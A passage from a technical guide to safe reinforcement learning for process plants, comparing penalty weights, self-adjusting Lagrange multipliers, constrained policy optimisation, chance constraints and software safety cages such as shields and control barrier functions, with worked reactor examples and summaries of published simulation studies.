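An engineer who started with a weight of 20 and doubled it each time would need seven training runs to get the reactor below 1%, ending at a weight of 1,280. Ramirez and colleagues also describe a seven-run search, on a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. Two runs bracketed the answer and five narrowed it down. Each run is a full training, and the later section on commissioning costs covers the working time this takes.

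The total reward is a poor guide during this search. When the product price doubles in the reactor example, the total rises from 82 to 168 euros an hour, but the time above the limit also doubles. The logs therefore need a separate line for each part of the reward and for each limit.

| Problem | Typical signs in the logs |
|---|---|
| Weight too low | Performance rises but violations do not fall; the setpoint sits at the end of its range |
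| Weight too high | Violations disappear and output drops; value estimates have large errors; results differ widely between random starts |
| Prices, noise or units have changed | The violation rate shifts, although nobody changed the weight |
| Weights interact | Violations of one limit fall while those of another rise |
| No protection while learning | The final test is clean, but the running total contains many early violations |

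These signs can have other causes. A faulty sensor also shifts the violation rate, and an agent can sit at the end of its range because the best operating point is there. Changing one weight at a time and repeating the run helps distinguish between the causes.

### Comparisons with other methods

Several researchers have compared penalties with methods that rule out violations by design. In *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, Kiemel and Kröger (2021) trained agents to move all seven joints of a simulated industrial robot as fast as possible without exceeding their limits. They compared two penalties with their own method, which calculated the range of safe accelerations at every step and let the agent choose only within it. The "hard" penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded its position or speed limit, while the "soft" penalty began to reduce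 the reward at 50% of the limit. They tested each trained policy on 1,000 five-second movements.

| Decisions per second | Method | Average speed (1 = maximum) | Movements with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Safe range | 0.91 | 0% |
| 240 | Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% |
| 240 | Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% |
| 20 | Safe range | 0.88 | 0% |
| 20 | Soft penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| 20 | Hard penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% |

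Both penalties made the robot slower and still allowed violations. The soft penalty discouraged the agent from working near the limits, where it earns most of its reward in this task. The hard penalty was milder than its name suggests, because the agent lost only that step's reward when it violated a limit. A larger deduction might have reduced the violations, but the published comparison does not include one.

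Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, simulated a power grid with three generators, three loads and three controllable sources such as batteries. The agent adjusted the controllable sources every 0.05 seconds to keep the grid stable, and the generators' rotor angles had to stay within 0.1 radians of their normal values. For the penalised agent, the researchers tuned the penalty weight by hand, since a low weight would not discourage violations and a high one might prevent the training from converging.

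In the training run that Tabas and Zhang show, the penalised agent broke the limit in early episodes and later learned to respect it, but broke it again in a test. They point out that an agent can see only a limited number of disturbances in training, and that a good record on those does not guarantee safety on others. Their own controller, which could choose only safe actions, stayed within the limit in both training and testing. They give example runs but no violation rates, so the study shows that an agent can break a limit it had learned to respect in training, but not how often this happens.

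*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) reports the most systematic search for a penalty weight, in a simulated chemical plant with ten production units. Each unit has a tank and its own agent, which opens or closes three inflows every half second. Inflows from other units are free, while those from outside suppliers vary in price. No tank may reach 50 litres, and the two units that supply the consumers may not run empty.

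The researchers started with a penalty of 100 for each unsafe step and doubled it until safety began to worsen again. They settled on 25,600, so they must have tried at least nine values. The same procedure gave 1,600 for their other task, in which a line of cars had to keep a safe distance.

The lowest cost that penalised agents reached in the chemical plant was 291. The best result overall, 172, came from agents with shields, software that removes unsafe actions before an agent chooses. The penalty does not explain the whole gap, because shielded agents that trained together reached only 292. The improvement to 172 came from training them one after another, with a different learning algorithm from the one the penalised agents used. The shields did, however, guarantee safety in the model.

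The cars show more clearly how an agent treats a penalty. The best penalised policy had a cost of 16,854, well below the 26,435 of the best shielded one. When Brorholt and colleagues inspected the penalised policy, they found that the cars drove very close together and risked a crash. The agents had learned that driving this way was worth an occasional penalty, a trade-off that penalties always allow.

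All three studies used simulators and compared the researchers' own method with the penalty as a baseline. Researchers usually put less effort into tuning a baseline, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. The violations themselves are less doubtful, because a penalty does not make them impossible.

### Raising the weight during training

Many agents use a neural network to estimate the long-run value of each action. A large penalty weight makes those values drop sharply at the limit, and the network smooths out the drop, so its estimates are also wrong on the safe side. One remedy, proposed by Yoo, Zavala and Lee (2020) in *A Dynamic Penalty Function Approach for Constraint-Handling in Reinforcement Learning*, is to start with a small weight, which produces values the network can represent easily, and raise it in steps.

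The algorithm doubles the penalty weight whenever the network's error falls below 30% of its maximum, until the weight reaches a ceiling. If there are several limits, a formula combines them into one number that stays close to the largest violation, so a single weight is enough.

They tested the rule on a simulated vehicle with limits on position and speed. The weight rose from 0.05 to 20, while the comparison agents had a flat or linear penalty fixed at 20. They trained 100 agents with each method, from different random starts, for 2,000 episodes per agent.

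| Penalty | Policies with no violations | Of these, also with low cost | Average violation of the other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, fixed | 82 | 42 | 0.948 |
| Linear, fixed | 62 | 48 | 2.051 |
| Linear, rising | 93 | 83 | 0.137 |

This is good evidence that how the penalty weight changes during training matters, as well as its final value. Half of the flat-penalty agents that obeyed the limits had high costs, which fits the explanation that errors had spread into the safe region. But the task was small and had no random disturbances, and someone still had to choose the starting weight, the ceiling of 20, the error threshold and the rate of increase. The method is also a poor fit for training on a real plant, because it penalizes violations least at the beginning, when the agent knows least. The next section covers algorithms that raise or lower the weight until the plant meets a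 stated budget.

### Calculating a lower bound

Another repair replaces the guess with a calculation. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, consider tasks in which an agent has to reach a target without breaking a limit on the way. The agent receives a reward α at the target and a penalty λ for a violation, which also ends the episode. If the aim is to minimise a cost such as fuel, and there is no discounting, the penalty must satisfy

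λ > α

The penalty weight must also be small enough that the total penalty on a safe trip can never exceed the reward for arriving. Otherwise the agent might earn a higher return by not completing the task.

If the aim is to arrive as soon as possible, later rewards and penalties count for less, and the bound becomes

λ > α · γ^(*t*c − *t*max)

Here γ is the discount factor, *t*c is the shortest time in which the agent could reach the target if it ignored the limit, and *t*max is the longest time allowed. Because γ is below 1 and *t*c is below *t*max, the bound is larger than α. It has to be larger because discounting reduces the penalty for a violation late in the episode.

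Ni and colleagues tried this on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. With α = 10 and γ = 0.99, they set the penalty to 12.5, close to the bound. A penalty a tenth as large led to more collisions, while one ten times as large prevented collisions but made the agents slower and caused them to fail more often to cover the landmarks. The results, from three random starts per setting, support the advice to stay just above the bound.

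The calculation needs information that the engineer may not have. To find *t*c, Ni and colleagues first train agents on the task without the collision limit. They then train them to make the fastest safe trip, which bounds the fuel cost. Although each stage starts from the previous stage's policy, the three stages of the fastest-trip task alone took 70 million training steps.

A more serious restriction for plants is that the proofs assume a system without noise. In the reactor example, the lower bound on the weight is 10 when the temperature doesn't vary, so a weight of 12 would look safe. But if the temperature varies by 2 degrees either way, that weight leaves the reactor above its limit 83% of the time.

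### When a penalty is good enough

Penalties remain popular because they take a few lines of code, work with any learning algorithm and need no model to predict which actions are safe. They also still favour the smallest violation when the plant temporarily cannot meet a requirement, such as while a cold building warms up. A strict constraint has no solution in that case and needs a special rule.

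Hand-tuned penalties can also work well. In *PC-Gym*, a collection of simulated process-control tasks, Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to follow changing concentration targets in a reactor while keeping the reactor's temperature between 321 and 327 K. A linear penalty with a weight of 1 cut the measured probability of a violation from 0.0727 to 0.0003. The agent was somewhat more cautious than necessary, judging by an MPC controller with perfect knowledge of the process. According to *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a well-chosen fixed penalty kept a simulated four-legged robot within its limits throughout learning, although the paper favours weights that adjust automatically.

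A penalty is the better choice for some goals. Chen and colleagues rescored their buildings with less weight on comfort. Once comfort was worth less than its shadow price, controllers with a suitable penalty beat those with a strict constraint, by 28% in the most extreme case, because they allowed small discomforts that would have been expensive to avoid. Ramirez and colleagues also accept penalties for preferences and object to them only for non-negotiable requirements.

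A penalty is easiest to justify when a violation has a price, such as the discount on off-specification product from a fired heater. The engineer can then use that loss as the penalty weight and update it when prices change, instead of searching for a weight.

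## Stating limits as constraints: multipliers that adjust themselves

A plant's specification usually states how much violation is allowed, such as how far or for how long a temperature may exceed its limit. A penalty weight instead sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of violation. In constrained RL, the engineer specifies the allowed violation and the training algorithm finds the weight.

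The engineer keeps two scores. The reward now measures performance only, while a separate number, the cost, measures how badly each step violates the limit. This makes the task a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action:

maximise *J*R(π) subject to *J*C(π) ≤ *d*

Here π is the policy, *J*R its expected reward, *J*C its expected cost and *d* the budget. If there are several limits, each has its own cost and budget. The expected values can be per-step averages or discounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.99, a discounted total is about 100 times the per-step average, so entering a per-step budget into software that compares totals makes the limit about 100 times too strict.

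### From a budget to a multiplier

The usual solution combines the two scores into one function, the Lagrangian:

*L*(π, λ) = *J*R(π) − λ · (*J*C(π) − *d*), with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm searches for the policy that maximizes *L* and the Lagrange multiplier λ that minimizes it. If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers *L* without limit and that policy cannot be the best. If a policy is within the budget, *L* is smallest at λ = 0, where only the reward remains. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within the budget.

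While the multiplier is fixed, the term λ*d* is a constant, and the agent trains on an ordinary penalised reward with λ as the weight. The algorithm then adjusts λ. Raising λ by one unit changes *L* by −(*J*C − *d*), so a small step that lowers *L* is

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (measured cost − *d*)

with any negative result set to zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation, which rises when the cost is above the budget and can fall when the policy is cautious.

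Take the reactor from the previous section, which earns 10 euros an hour per degree and has a limit of 90 °C. Suppose the budget is an average excess of 0.02 °C. The best setpoint for a multiplier λ leaves an average excess of 200/λ², or 800/λ² once the product price doubles. With a step size of 1,000, and an agent that finds the best setpoint before each update, training goes like this:

| Update | Multiplier, original price | Average excess | Multiplier, doubled price | Average excess |
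|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 0.080 °C | 100 | 0.080 °C |
| 1 | 110 | 0.017 °C | 160 | 0.031 °C |
| 2 | 107 | 0.018 °C | 171 | 0.027 °C |
| 3 | 104 | 0.018 °C | 179 | 0.025 °C |
| Eventually | 100 | 0.020 °C | 200 | 0.020 °C |

The setpoint ends at 88.4 °C in both cases, and nobody has to reset the multiplier when the price changes. The multiplier's final value is also the shadow price of the budget, so the owner can use it to see what the limit costs. At a multiplier of 100, for example, allowing another 0.001 °C of average excess would earn about 10 cents an hour.

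The multiplier works only while the agent is learning. If the engineers freeze the policy at 88.4 °C and the temperature then starts to vary by 4 degrees instead of 2, the average excess rises to 0.36 °C, 18 times the budget, and nothing corrects it until they retrain the agent.

Even when the policy meets the budget exactly, the reactor is above 90 °C 10% of the time, because the budget is an average. To reduce this to 1%, the engineer would have to cut the budget to 0.0002 °C.

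### Finding the multiplier in practice

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how much the multiplier affects an agent's final reward and cost. In their four simulated tasks, a small robot had to move around, reach goals, press buttons or push a box while keeping its cost below 25. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers, repeated each setting from 10 random starts, and plotted the results against the multiplier.

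The best multiplier differed from task to task, and the reward dropped when the multiplier was higher than necessary. Spoor and colleagues found no general rule for choosing it. The automatic update, with no search, matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on the other two. This is good evidence that the update can replace the search for a weight, at least in simulated navigation. In practice it would save fewer than the study's 250 training runs per task, since an engineer looking for one good weight would not map the whole curve.

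The agents with self-adjusting multipliers first pursued reward and broke the limit, then moved back towards the budget, while agents with the best fixed multiplier improved more gradually and cautiously. This hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real plant the agents would break actual operating limits early in training.

The multiplier also oscillated. The reactor example assumes that the agent finds the best setpoint between updates, but a real policy changes gradually while the multiplier adds up all the past excess. By the time the cost has fallen to the budget, the multiplier is too high, and the policy becomes more cautious than necessary. The multiplier then falls, and the agent moves back towards the limit and overshoots it again. Even an agent that adapted instantly would keep oscillating if the step size were too large (above 5,000 in the reactor example).

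Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, traces part of the problem to software defaults. Convergence proofs for constrained RL generally assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. In three reference implementations, the multiplier's default step size is 117 to 167 times the policy's. Spoor and colleagues used one of these default pairs. Close to the solution, Baelde models the policy and multiplier as an oscillator with a damping ratio of

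ζ = *a* / (2*c*√*r*)

where *r* is the multiplier's step size divided by the policy's, *a* is the curvature of the training objective and *c* is the sensitivity of the cost to the policy. Making *r* four times as large halves the damping. The defaults have a practical motive, however, because a slow multiplier leaves the limit violated for longer.

Baelde's analysis also covers conditions that change in a regular cycle, as prices and heat demand do in many plants. The policy often learns from a neural network's estimate of the cost, which lags behind such changes, while the multiplier responds to the raw measurement. This mismatch can make the multiplier oscillate strongly. Using the estimate for both removes this cause of oscillation, but any bias in the estimate then shifts the limit the agent actually obeys.

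### PID control of the multiplier

Control engineers will recognise the plain update as the integral term of a PID controller. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added the other two terms:

λ = *K*p · *e* + *K*i · (sum of past *e*) + *K*d · (latest rise in cost)

with *e* for the measured cost minus the budget, and negative results again set to zero. The proportional term falls as soon as the excess does, and the derivative term reacts to a rising cost before the excess has built up.

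Spoor and colleagues tested one setting of this controller, without the derivative term. The table gives the best reward within the budget and the share of time steps with a violation after the agent first reached the budget.

| Task | Reward, plain update | Violations | Reward, PID update | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | Never reached the budget | – |
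| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

The PID update made the multiplier steadier in all four tasks but reduced violations in only two. Other gains might have done better, but the engineer now has to tune several gains instead of one penalty weight. *LOCU* (2026), which tested several sets of gains, says that choosing them "remains a practical bottleneck".

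Researchers are still working on alternatives. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation in simulation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates each new multiplier from a fixed batch of training data. Engineers still have to test the multiplier's step size and gains during commissioning, although these may need less attention than a weight that changes with every price.

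### A budget for cooling an office

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) enforces a budget without a multiplier that builds up over time. At each update, it solves a small approximate problem to find the step that most improves the reward while keeping the expected cost within the budget and the new policy close to the current one. If no step meets both conditions, it takes one that only reduces violations.

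*Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies* (Sanchez and Cai, 2025) tested CPO on a simulated office of about 100 m² in Indiana. The agent chose the room's temperature setpoint every 15 minutes. Electricity cost almost three times as much from noon to 6 p.m. as at other times, so cooling the building beforehand could save money. During working hours the temperature had to stay between 21.5 and 23.5 °C.

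The savings below are relative to an MPC controller that minimised energy use and ignored prices. One degree-step is one degree outside the comfort band for 15 minutes. The penalty rows all use PPO, a standard algorithm.

| Controller | Cost saving | Violations in a month (degree-steps) |
|---|---|---|
| MPC minimising cost | 22.5% | 0 |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 26.2% | 155.4 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 25.9% | 121.4 |
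| Penalty weight 1 | 9.0% | 5.5 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 8.4% | 0.36 |
| CPO, neural network | 12.3% | 4.2 |
| CPO, linear policy | 16.1% | 1.3 |

Sanchez and Cai call the 16.1% cost saving comparable to MPC. It is about 71% of what the cost-minimising MPC saved, though that controller had a perfect model of the building, which no real controller would have. The agent cut the bill by moving consumption to cheaper hours, and used 30% more electricity than the energy-minimising controller.

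The budget explains only part of the advantage over penalties. The best agent had a linear policy, while all the penalised agents used neural networks. With a neural network, CPO saved about three percentage points more than the agent with a penalty weight of 1 and had slightly fewer violations, but the agent with a weight of 10 kept the temperature closer to the comfort band.

The results on sensitivity matter more for commissioning. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 1 cut violations by a factor of more than 20 but removed most of the saving. Every CPO budget that Sanchez and Cai tried from 0.1 to 5 gave a usable compromise, though a budget of zero made training unstable. An engineer might therefore need fewer trials to tune CPO. But the agent still needed more than ten months of data to learn a reasonable policy, so it would have to do most of its learning in a simulator.

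### Chance constraints and safety margins

An average cost does not show whether violations are spread over many batches or concentrated in a few. A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation directly:

P(no limit violated at any step of the batch) ≥ 1 − α

*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) argues that chemical plants need this kind of limit because meeting a constraint only on average is not enough for safety-critical equipment. The agent learns to predict the worst future violation each action could lead to, then chooses the best action whose predicted violation, plus a safety margin, stays below zero. The algorithm sets the margins by simulating 1,000 batches and adjusting until the share of batches with a violation reaches the target.

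In a simulated process that grows cyanobacteria for a pigment, the margins cut the probability of a violation from 82% to 1% and reduced output by about 2%. In a reactor that had to stay below 420 K and 800 litres, they cut the probability from 44% to 9%, close to the 10% target, but output fell by 22%. MPC without margins broke a limit in 53% and 66% of batches, respectively. It planned for average conditions and ran the process up to its limits, so ordinary variation often took the process over them.

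Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, calculate a starting value for the margin from a model that estimates its own uncertainty. For a standard deviation σ and a permitted probability ι for one limit,

margin = √((1 − ι)/ι) · σ

In their example, a simulated microalgae process with three limits and a total α of 0.001, ι is about 0.00033 and the margin is 55 standard deviations. The margin is this large because the formula has to hold for any distribution; normally distributed variation would need only about 3.4 standard deviations. The algorithm therefore searches for a factor between 0 and 1 to reduce each margin, training a new policy for each trial, so some tuning remains.

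The finished policy broke no limit in 500 simulated runs. It scored about 8% lower than a fixed plan without margins, but that plan stayed within all the limits in only 5 to 7% of runs. The 500 clean runs show with 95% confidence only that the probability of a violation is below about 0.6%, so they cannot confirm a target of 0.1%. The method still penalizes crossing the tightened limits, with a hand-set weight of 34.

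### Two speeds of learning for a nuclear plant

A chance constraint can also be replaced by a budget for the expected number of violating steps. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) assigns a cost of 1 to every step that violates a limit and 0 to every other step. The expected total cost is then the expected number of violating steps, and the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed it. For example, a budget of 0.01 violating steps per run keeps the probability of any violation during a run at or below 1%. The rule is cautious because a long excursion counts once for every step it lasts.

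One study applied self-adjusting multipliers to a simulated 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. The agent had to follow changing power demand while keeping one temperature in the secondary circuit above a minimum and another below a maximum. The multipliers started at zero and changed slowly, so they stayed nearly constant while the policy learned quickly. They could only rise, to stop the agent from swinging between safe and unsafe policies, but this meant that a multiplier that rose too far early in training could not come down again.

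With automatic multipliers, the plant was outside a limit 0.15% of the time in 30 test runs. With fixed weights, it was outside a limit 37% of the time at a weight of 0.1 and 0.33 to 0.49% of the time at weights from 0.3 to 0.5. The automatic multipliers therefore did only slightly better than a well-chosen weight, but they removed the need to search for one. A rate of 0.15% still means about three violating steps in a run of 2,250, far too many for the rule to guarantee anything about the probability of a run without violations.

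Sun and colleagues trained these agents on a fast approximation of the plant because each run of the detailed simulator takes days. They then trained another agent the same way and moved it to the detailed simulator, where its power requests began to oscillate when a temperature approached its limit. The oscillations made other variables unstable. Sun and colleagues suspect that the approximation missed the exponential response of reactor power to sudden changes.

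### Choosing a budget

A budget suits harm that builds up over time. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz et al., 2026) gives fuel and total exposure as natural examples. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) makes the same case for agriculture, where limits apply over a long season. The minimum mean running time of Darmstadt's heat and power units can also be written as a budget. The engineer could add 3 to the cost for each start, subtract 1 for each hour of running, and require the average cost to be zero or less.

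The budget should come from the damage or loss that the owner can accept, converted into the units of the cost. The result depends heavily on whether the cost measures the size of a violation or only counts it. Suppose the reactor's cost is 1 whenever the temperature is above 90 °C, and the budget is 10% of the time. As the previous section explained, the agent runs at 100 °C if the price of a violation is below 120 euros an hour and at 88 °C if it is above. The multiplier therefore moves back and forth around 120, and the agent runs at 100 °C after about one update in ten. The average over training meets the budget, but if training stops after one of those updates, the finished policy is always above the limit. A cost based on the size of the excess avoids this jump between temperatures. With either cost, the engineer should test the finished policy separately rather than rely on averages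 from training.

If the cost measures or counts violations, the budget should also be above zero. Such a cost is never negative, so with a budget of zero the multiplier can rise but never fall. In the reactor example it would keep rising for ever, because no finite multiplier brings the average excess to exactly zero. An average budget is unsuitable if the specification allows no violations.

### Recognising an impossible budget

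Sometimes no policy can meet the budget. Suppose deposits in the cooling system prevent the reactor from holding a setpoint below 89 °C, so the average excess is at least 0.125 °C. With a budget of 0.02 °C and a step size of 1,000, the multiplier rises by at least 105 at every update. The penalty soon far outweighs the earnings, but the violations continue.

*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) shows that, under its simplified assumptions about training, the multipliers stay below a fixed bound if at least one policy can meet all the budgets with some slack. The bound rises as the slack shrinks. A multiplier that keeps rising while the cost stays level therefore suggests that the budget is impossible or nearly impossible to meet.

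Engineers often cap the multiplier to protect training. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a cap of 100. Engineers must then log when the multiplier reaches the cap, because a multiplier held there can look as if it has converged.

A slow or badly tuned agent can produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, the engineer can train a second agent only to minimise violations. If its violations also stay above the budget, the likely remedies are a larger budget, more cooling capacity or a wider range of actions. If it meets the budget easily, the training settings are probably at fault.

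### Limits that need more than a budget

A self-adjusting multiplier is not enough protection on its own where a single violation, such as exceeding a vessel's maximum pressure, could injure someone or wreck equipment. Spoor and colleagues describe Lagrangian methods as ways to approach a good compromise over time "rather than as inherently safe methods". Using a separate multiplier for each state can make the controller more cautious in dangerous states, but according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the extra network that computes these multipliers makes oscillation worse.

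The same applies to any limit that must hold during training on the real plant. Multipliers often start at or near zero, so the agent is penalized only lightly for early violations, as with the rising penalty weight in the previous section.

Rare events are a further problem. If a dangerous temperature occurs in one episode in 1,000 and each update uses 20 episodes, about 98% of updates will include no dangerous temperatures. The multiplier falls after each of these updates, and the agent may stop avoiding dangerous temperatures before the next one occurs.

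Such limits need protection at every step, which the software safety cage provides, along with an interlock where the harm is severe. A budget can still reduce how often these layers have to act. The engineer can count the cage's interventions and set a budget for them, which encourages the agent to stay clear of the limit rather than rely on the safeguard as the pendulum controller did.

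## Building a software safety cage around the policy

Unlike a penalty or a budget, a safety cage can stop a particular action from reaching the plant. It has to predict the action's effect to do this, so every part of the cage needs some model of the plant. The simplest part uses a single number as its model, while the strongest parts need a description of how the plant's state changes and a bound on the errors in that description.

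### Range and rate limits

A range limit clips each action to a fixed interval, and a rate limit restricts how far the action may move in one step:

minimum ≤ *x* ≤ maximum and |new *x* − old *x*| ≤ *r*

The reactor in the example has a limit of 90 °C and earns 10 euros an hour per degree of setpoint. The self-adjusting multiplier settled at *x* = 8.4 (88.4 °C), which earns 84 euros an hour. Capping *x* at 8 removes all violations and lowers earnings by 4 euros an hour, to 80. The owner knows this cost in advance, and the agent doesn't need retraining.

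The cap relies on a single assumption, that the temperature never strays more than 2 degrees from the setpoint. If real variation reaches 3 degrees, the temperature peaks at 91 °C, and the capped reactor spends a sixth of its time above the limit. The engineer would have to lower the cap to 7, which costs another 10 euros an hour. A guarantee holds only while disturbances stay within the assumed bound, so an engineer who takes the bound from one calm month of data may get a cage that fails the next month. The more elaborate methods below have the same weakness, although their bounds are harder to find in the mathematics.

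A rate limit keeps each setpoint change small, which reduces temperature overshoot. If the setpoint jumps by 8 degrees and the temperature overshoots by a tenth of the jump, the reactor briefly runs 0.8 degrees hotter than the cap allowed for. Engineers can measure the overshoot with step tests on the existing control loop.

Both checks take a few comparisons, so any PLC can run them. But their limits are fixed, so they have to suit the worst conditions. If the cooling water is warm for three weeks in August, the cap has to be low all year. The other methods calculate the permitted actions from the plant's current state.

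### Action masking

When an agent chooses from a list, such as the 81 combinations of equipment settings in Darmstadt's heating network, the cage can delete the unsafe entries before the agent chooses. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a pre-shield, as opposed to a post-shield, which overwrites an unsafe choice. Common algorithms such as PPO have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. For algorithms without such a version, a post-shield is easier to install.

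Drawing up the list requires checking more than one step ahead. Suppose a tank overflows at 50 litres, an open valve adds up to 4 litres per step, and the flow continues for two steps after the command to close. At 43 litres with the valve open, the level can reach 51 litres whatever the agent does, so this state is already dangerous even though the tank has room for 7 more litres. The shield must therefore command the valve to close at 39 litres, since one more step with it open could bring the level to 43.

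The algorithm finds dangerous states by working backwards. It starts with the set of unsafe states, adds every state from which a disturbance could force the plant into that set regardless of the agent's action, and repeats until the set stops growing. An action is safe if no disturbance can then move the plant into the final set. Engineers can run the calculation before operation begins, in time proportional to the size of the model, which leaves little to compute at each step.

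The guarantee is absolute if the model includes everything the plant can do. When worst-case analysis rules out every action, engineers can use probabilities instead. An action then counts as safe if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps does not exceed a threshold, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. That assumption weakens the guarantee. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, one action carries a 10% risk, another carries none, and the threshold is 10% over four steps. The shield permits the risky action every time, because the agent could take the safe action from then on. An agent that takes the risky action four times in a row runs a total risk of 34%.

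The main obstacle is the size of the state space. Shields can handle models with billions of states, but dividing ten measurements into 100 intervals each gives 10²⁰. Leaving out measurements that are irrelevant to safety helps. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) avoids calculating transitions exactly by dividing the state space into boxes, simulating the system from a few points in each box and recording where the runs end. The samples can miss a dangerous route, so the resulting shields are supported statistically but not guaranteed to be safe.

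### Projection to the nearest safe action

Setpoints and valve positions vary continuously, so there is no list to shorten. A safety filter, the part of the cage that changes an unsafe action into a nearby safe one, solves a small optimisation problem instead. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, gave an early and very simple version:

minimise ½‖*a* − *p*‖² subject to *c* + *g*·*a* ≤ *C*

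Here *p* is the agent's proposal, *a* the executed action, *c* the present value of the limited quantity and *C* its limit. The vector *g* states how strongly each part of the action affects that quantity by the next step. A neural network learns *g* from recorded data before the agent starts training. If only one limit is active at a time, the solution is a formula:

*a* = *p* − *λg*, with *λ* = (*c* + *g*·*p* − *C*) / (*g*·*g*), or zero if that is negative

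Suppose a reactor is at 88 °C with a limit of 90 °C. One unit of heating adds 2 degrees by the next step, and one unit of feed adds 1 degree. The agent proposes one unit of each, which would bring the reactor to 91 °C. The excess is 1 degree and *g*·*g* is 2² + 1² = 5, so *λ* is 0.2. The filter executes 0.6 units of heating and 0.8 of feed, which brings the predicted temperature to exactly 90 °C. Heating is cut more because it has the larger effect. The result also depends on each action's units, so the actions need to be scaled so that equal distances mean roughly equal disruption to the process.

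The formula takes a few multiplications. With several active limits, the filter needs a general solver for quadratic programs, which are problems with a squared objective and linear constraints.

The guarantee covers only one step, so this filter would accept an open valve at 43 litres in the tank example, because the next level is only 47. Dalal and colleagues argue that in many physical systems, including data-centre cooling, a correction within one or a few steps is enough if the limit has some slack. The filter also depends on the learned *g*, which they trained on 1,000 simulated episodes of random actions per task. No plant manager would permit random actions on a real plant. Ordinary plant records contain smaller and more cautious moves, so *g* would be least reliable for the unusual actions the filter is meant to catch.

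### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the plant slow down as it approaches a limit. Let *h* be the remaining distance to the limit, so that the plant is safe while *h* is zero or more. The filter picks the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*λh*

For the reactor, *h* is 90 − *T*, so the temperature *T* may rise by at most *λ*(90 − *T*) degrees a minute. With *λ* = 0.1, this permits a rise of 1 degree a minute at 80 °C, 0.1 degrees a minute at 89 °C and none at 90 °C. The filter needs a model of how the action affects the rate of temperature change. The engineer must also check that the plant always has enough cooling to stay within this limit, because the formula does not ensure it.

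Some quantities respond to the action indirectly. A robot's motors set the acceleration of a joint, which changes its speed and only then its position. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, therefore limit the acceleration by both the speed and the distance left:

acceleration ≤ −*λ* · speed + (*λ*²/4*ζ*²) · distance to the limit

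with *ζ* of at least 1, where larger values brake earlier.

They also calculate how a faulty model weakens the guarantee. If unmodelled effects can change the limited quantity by up to *δ* per unit of time, a plant that starts inside its limit can exceed it by up to *δ*/*λ*. For example, if a fouled cooler adds an unexpected 0.05 degrees a minute, the reactor with *λ* = 0.1 can reach 90.5 °C. An engineer who knows *δ* can lower the limit by *δ*/*λ*.

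On a real humanoid robot with 19 joints, a walking policy broke limits 10.04 times a second, despite training that discouraged violations. With the filter, the rate fell to 0.80. In simulation, where the model was nearly exact, it fell from 3.14 to zero, which fits the theory. However, 8.97 of the real robot's violations per second were of torque limits, and a simple range limit would have prevented those too. Violations of the joint speed limits, for which the barrier matters more, fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 a second, and rose to 1.32 with a second version of the filter. The robot's documented mass was more than 8 kg off, and the team's corrections to the model were only partly successful.

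A safety cage enforces only the limits that engineers put into it. In a simulated stress test, the filter removed every violation, but every run still ended with the robot falling over because none of the constraints covered balance.

The calculation took about 0.35 milliseconds per cycle on a laptop processor, well within the robot's 2.5-millisecond control period.

### Predictive filters

Engineers have to find a barrier function before operation, which is difficult for a plant with many interacting variables. A predictive safety filter uses the machinery of MPC to look for a safe route at every step. It searches for the sequence of actions whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal, subject to three conditions:

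- The predicted states follow the plant model.
- Every state that the disturbances could produce lies within the limits for the next *H* steps.
- The sequence ends in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can hold the plant indefinitely.

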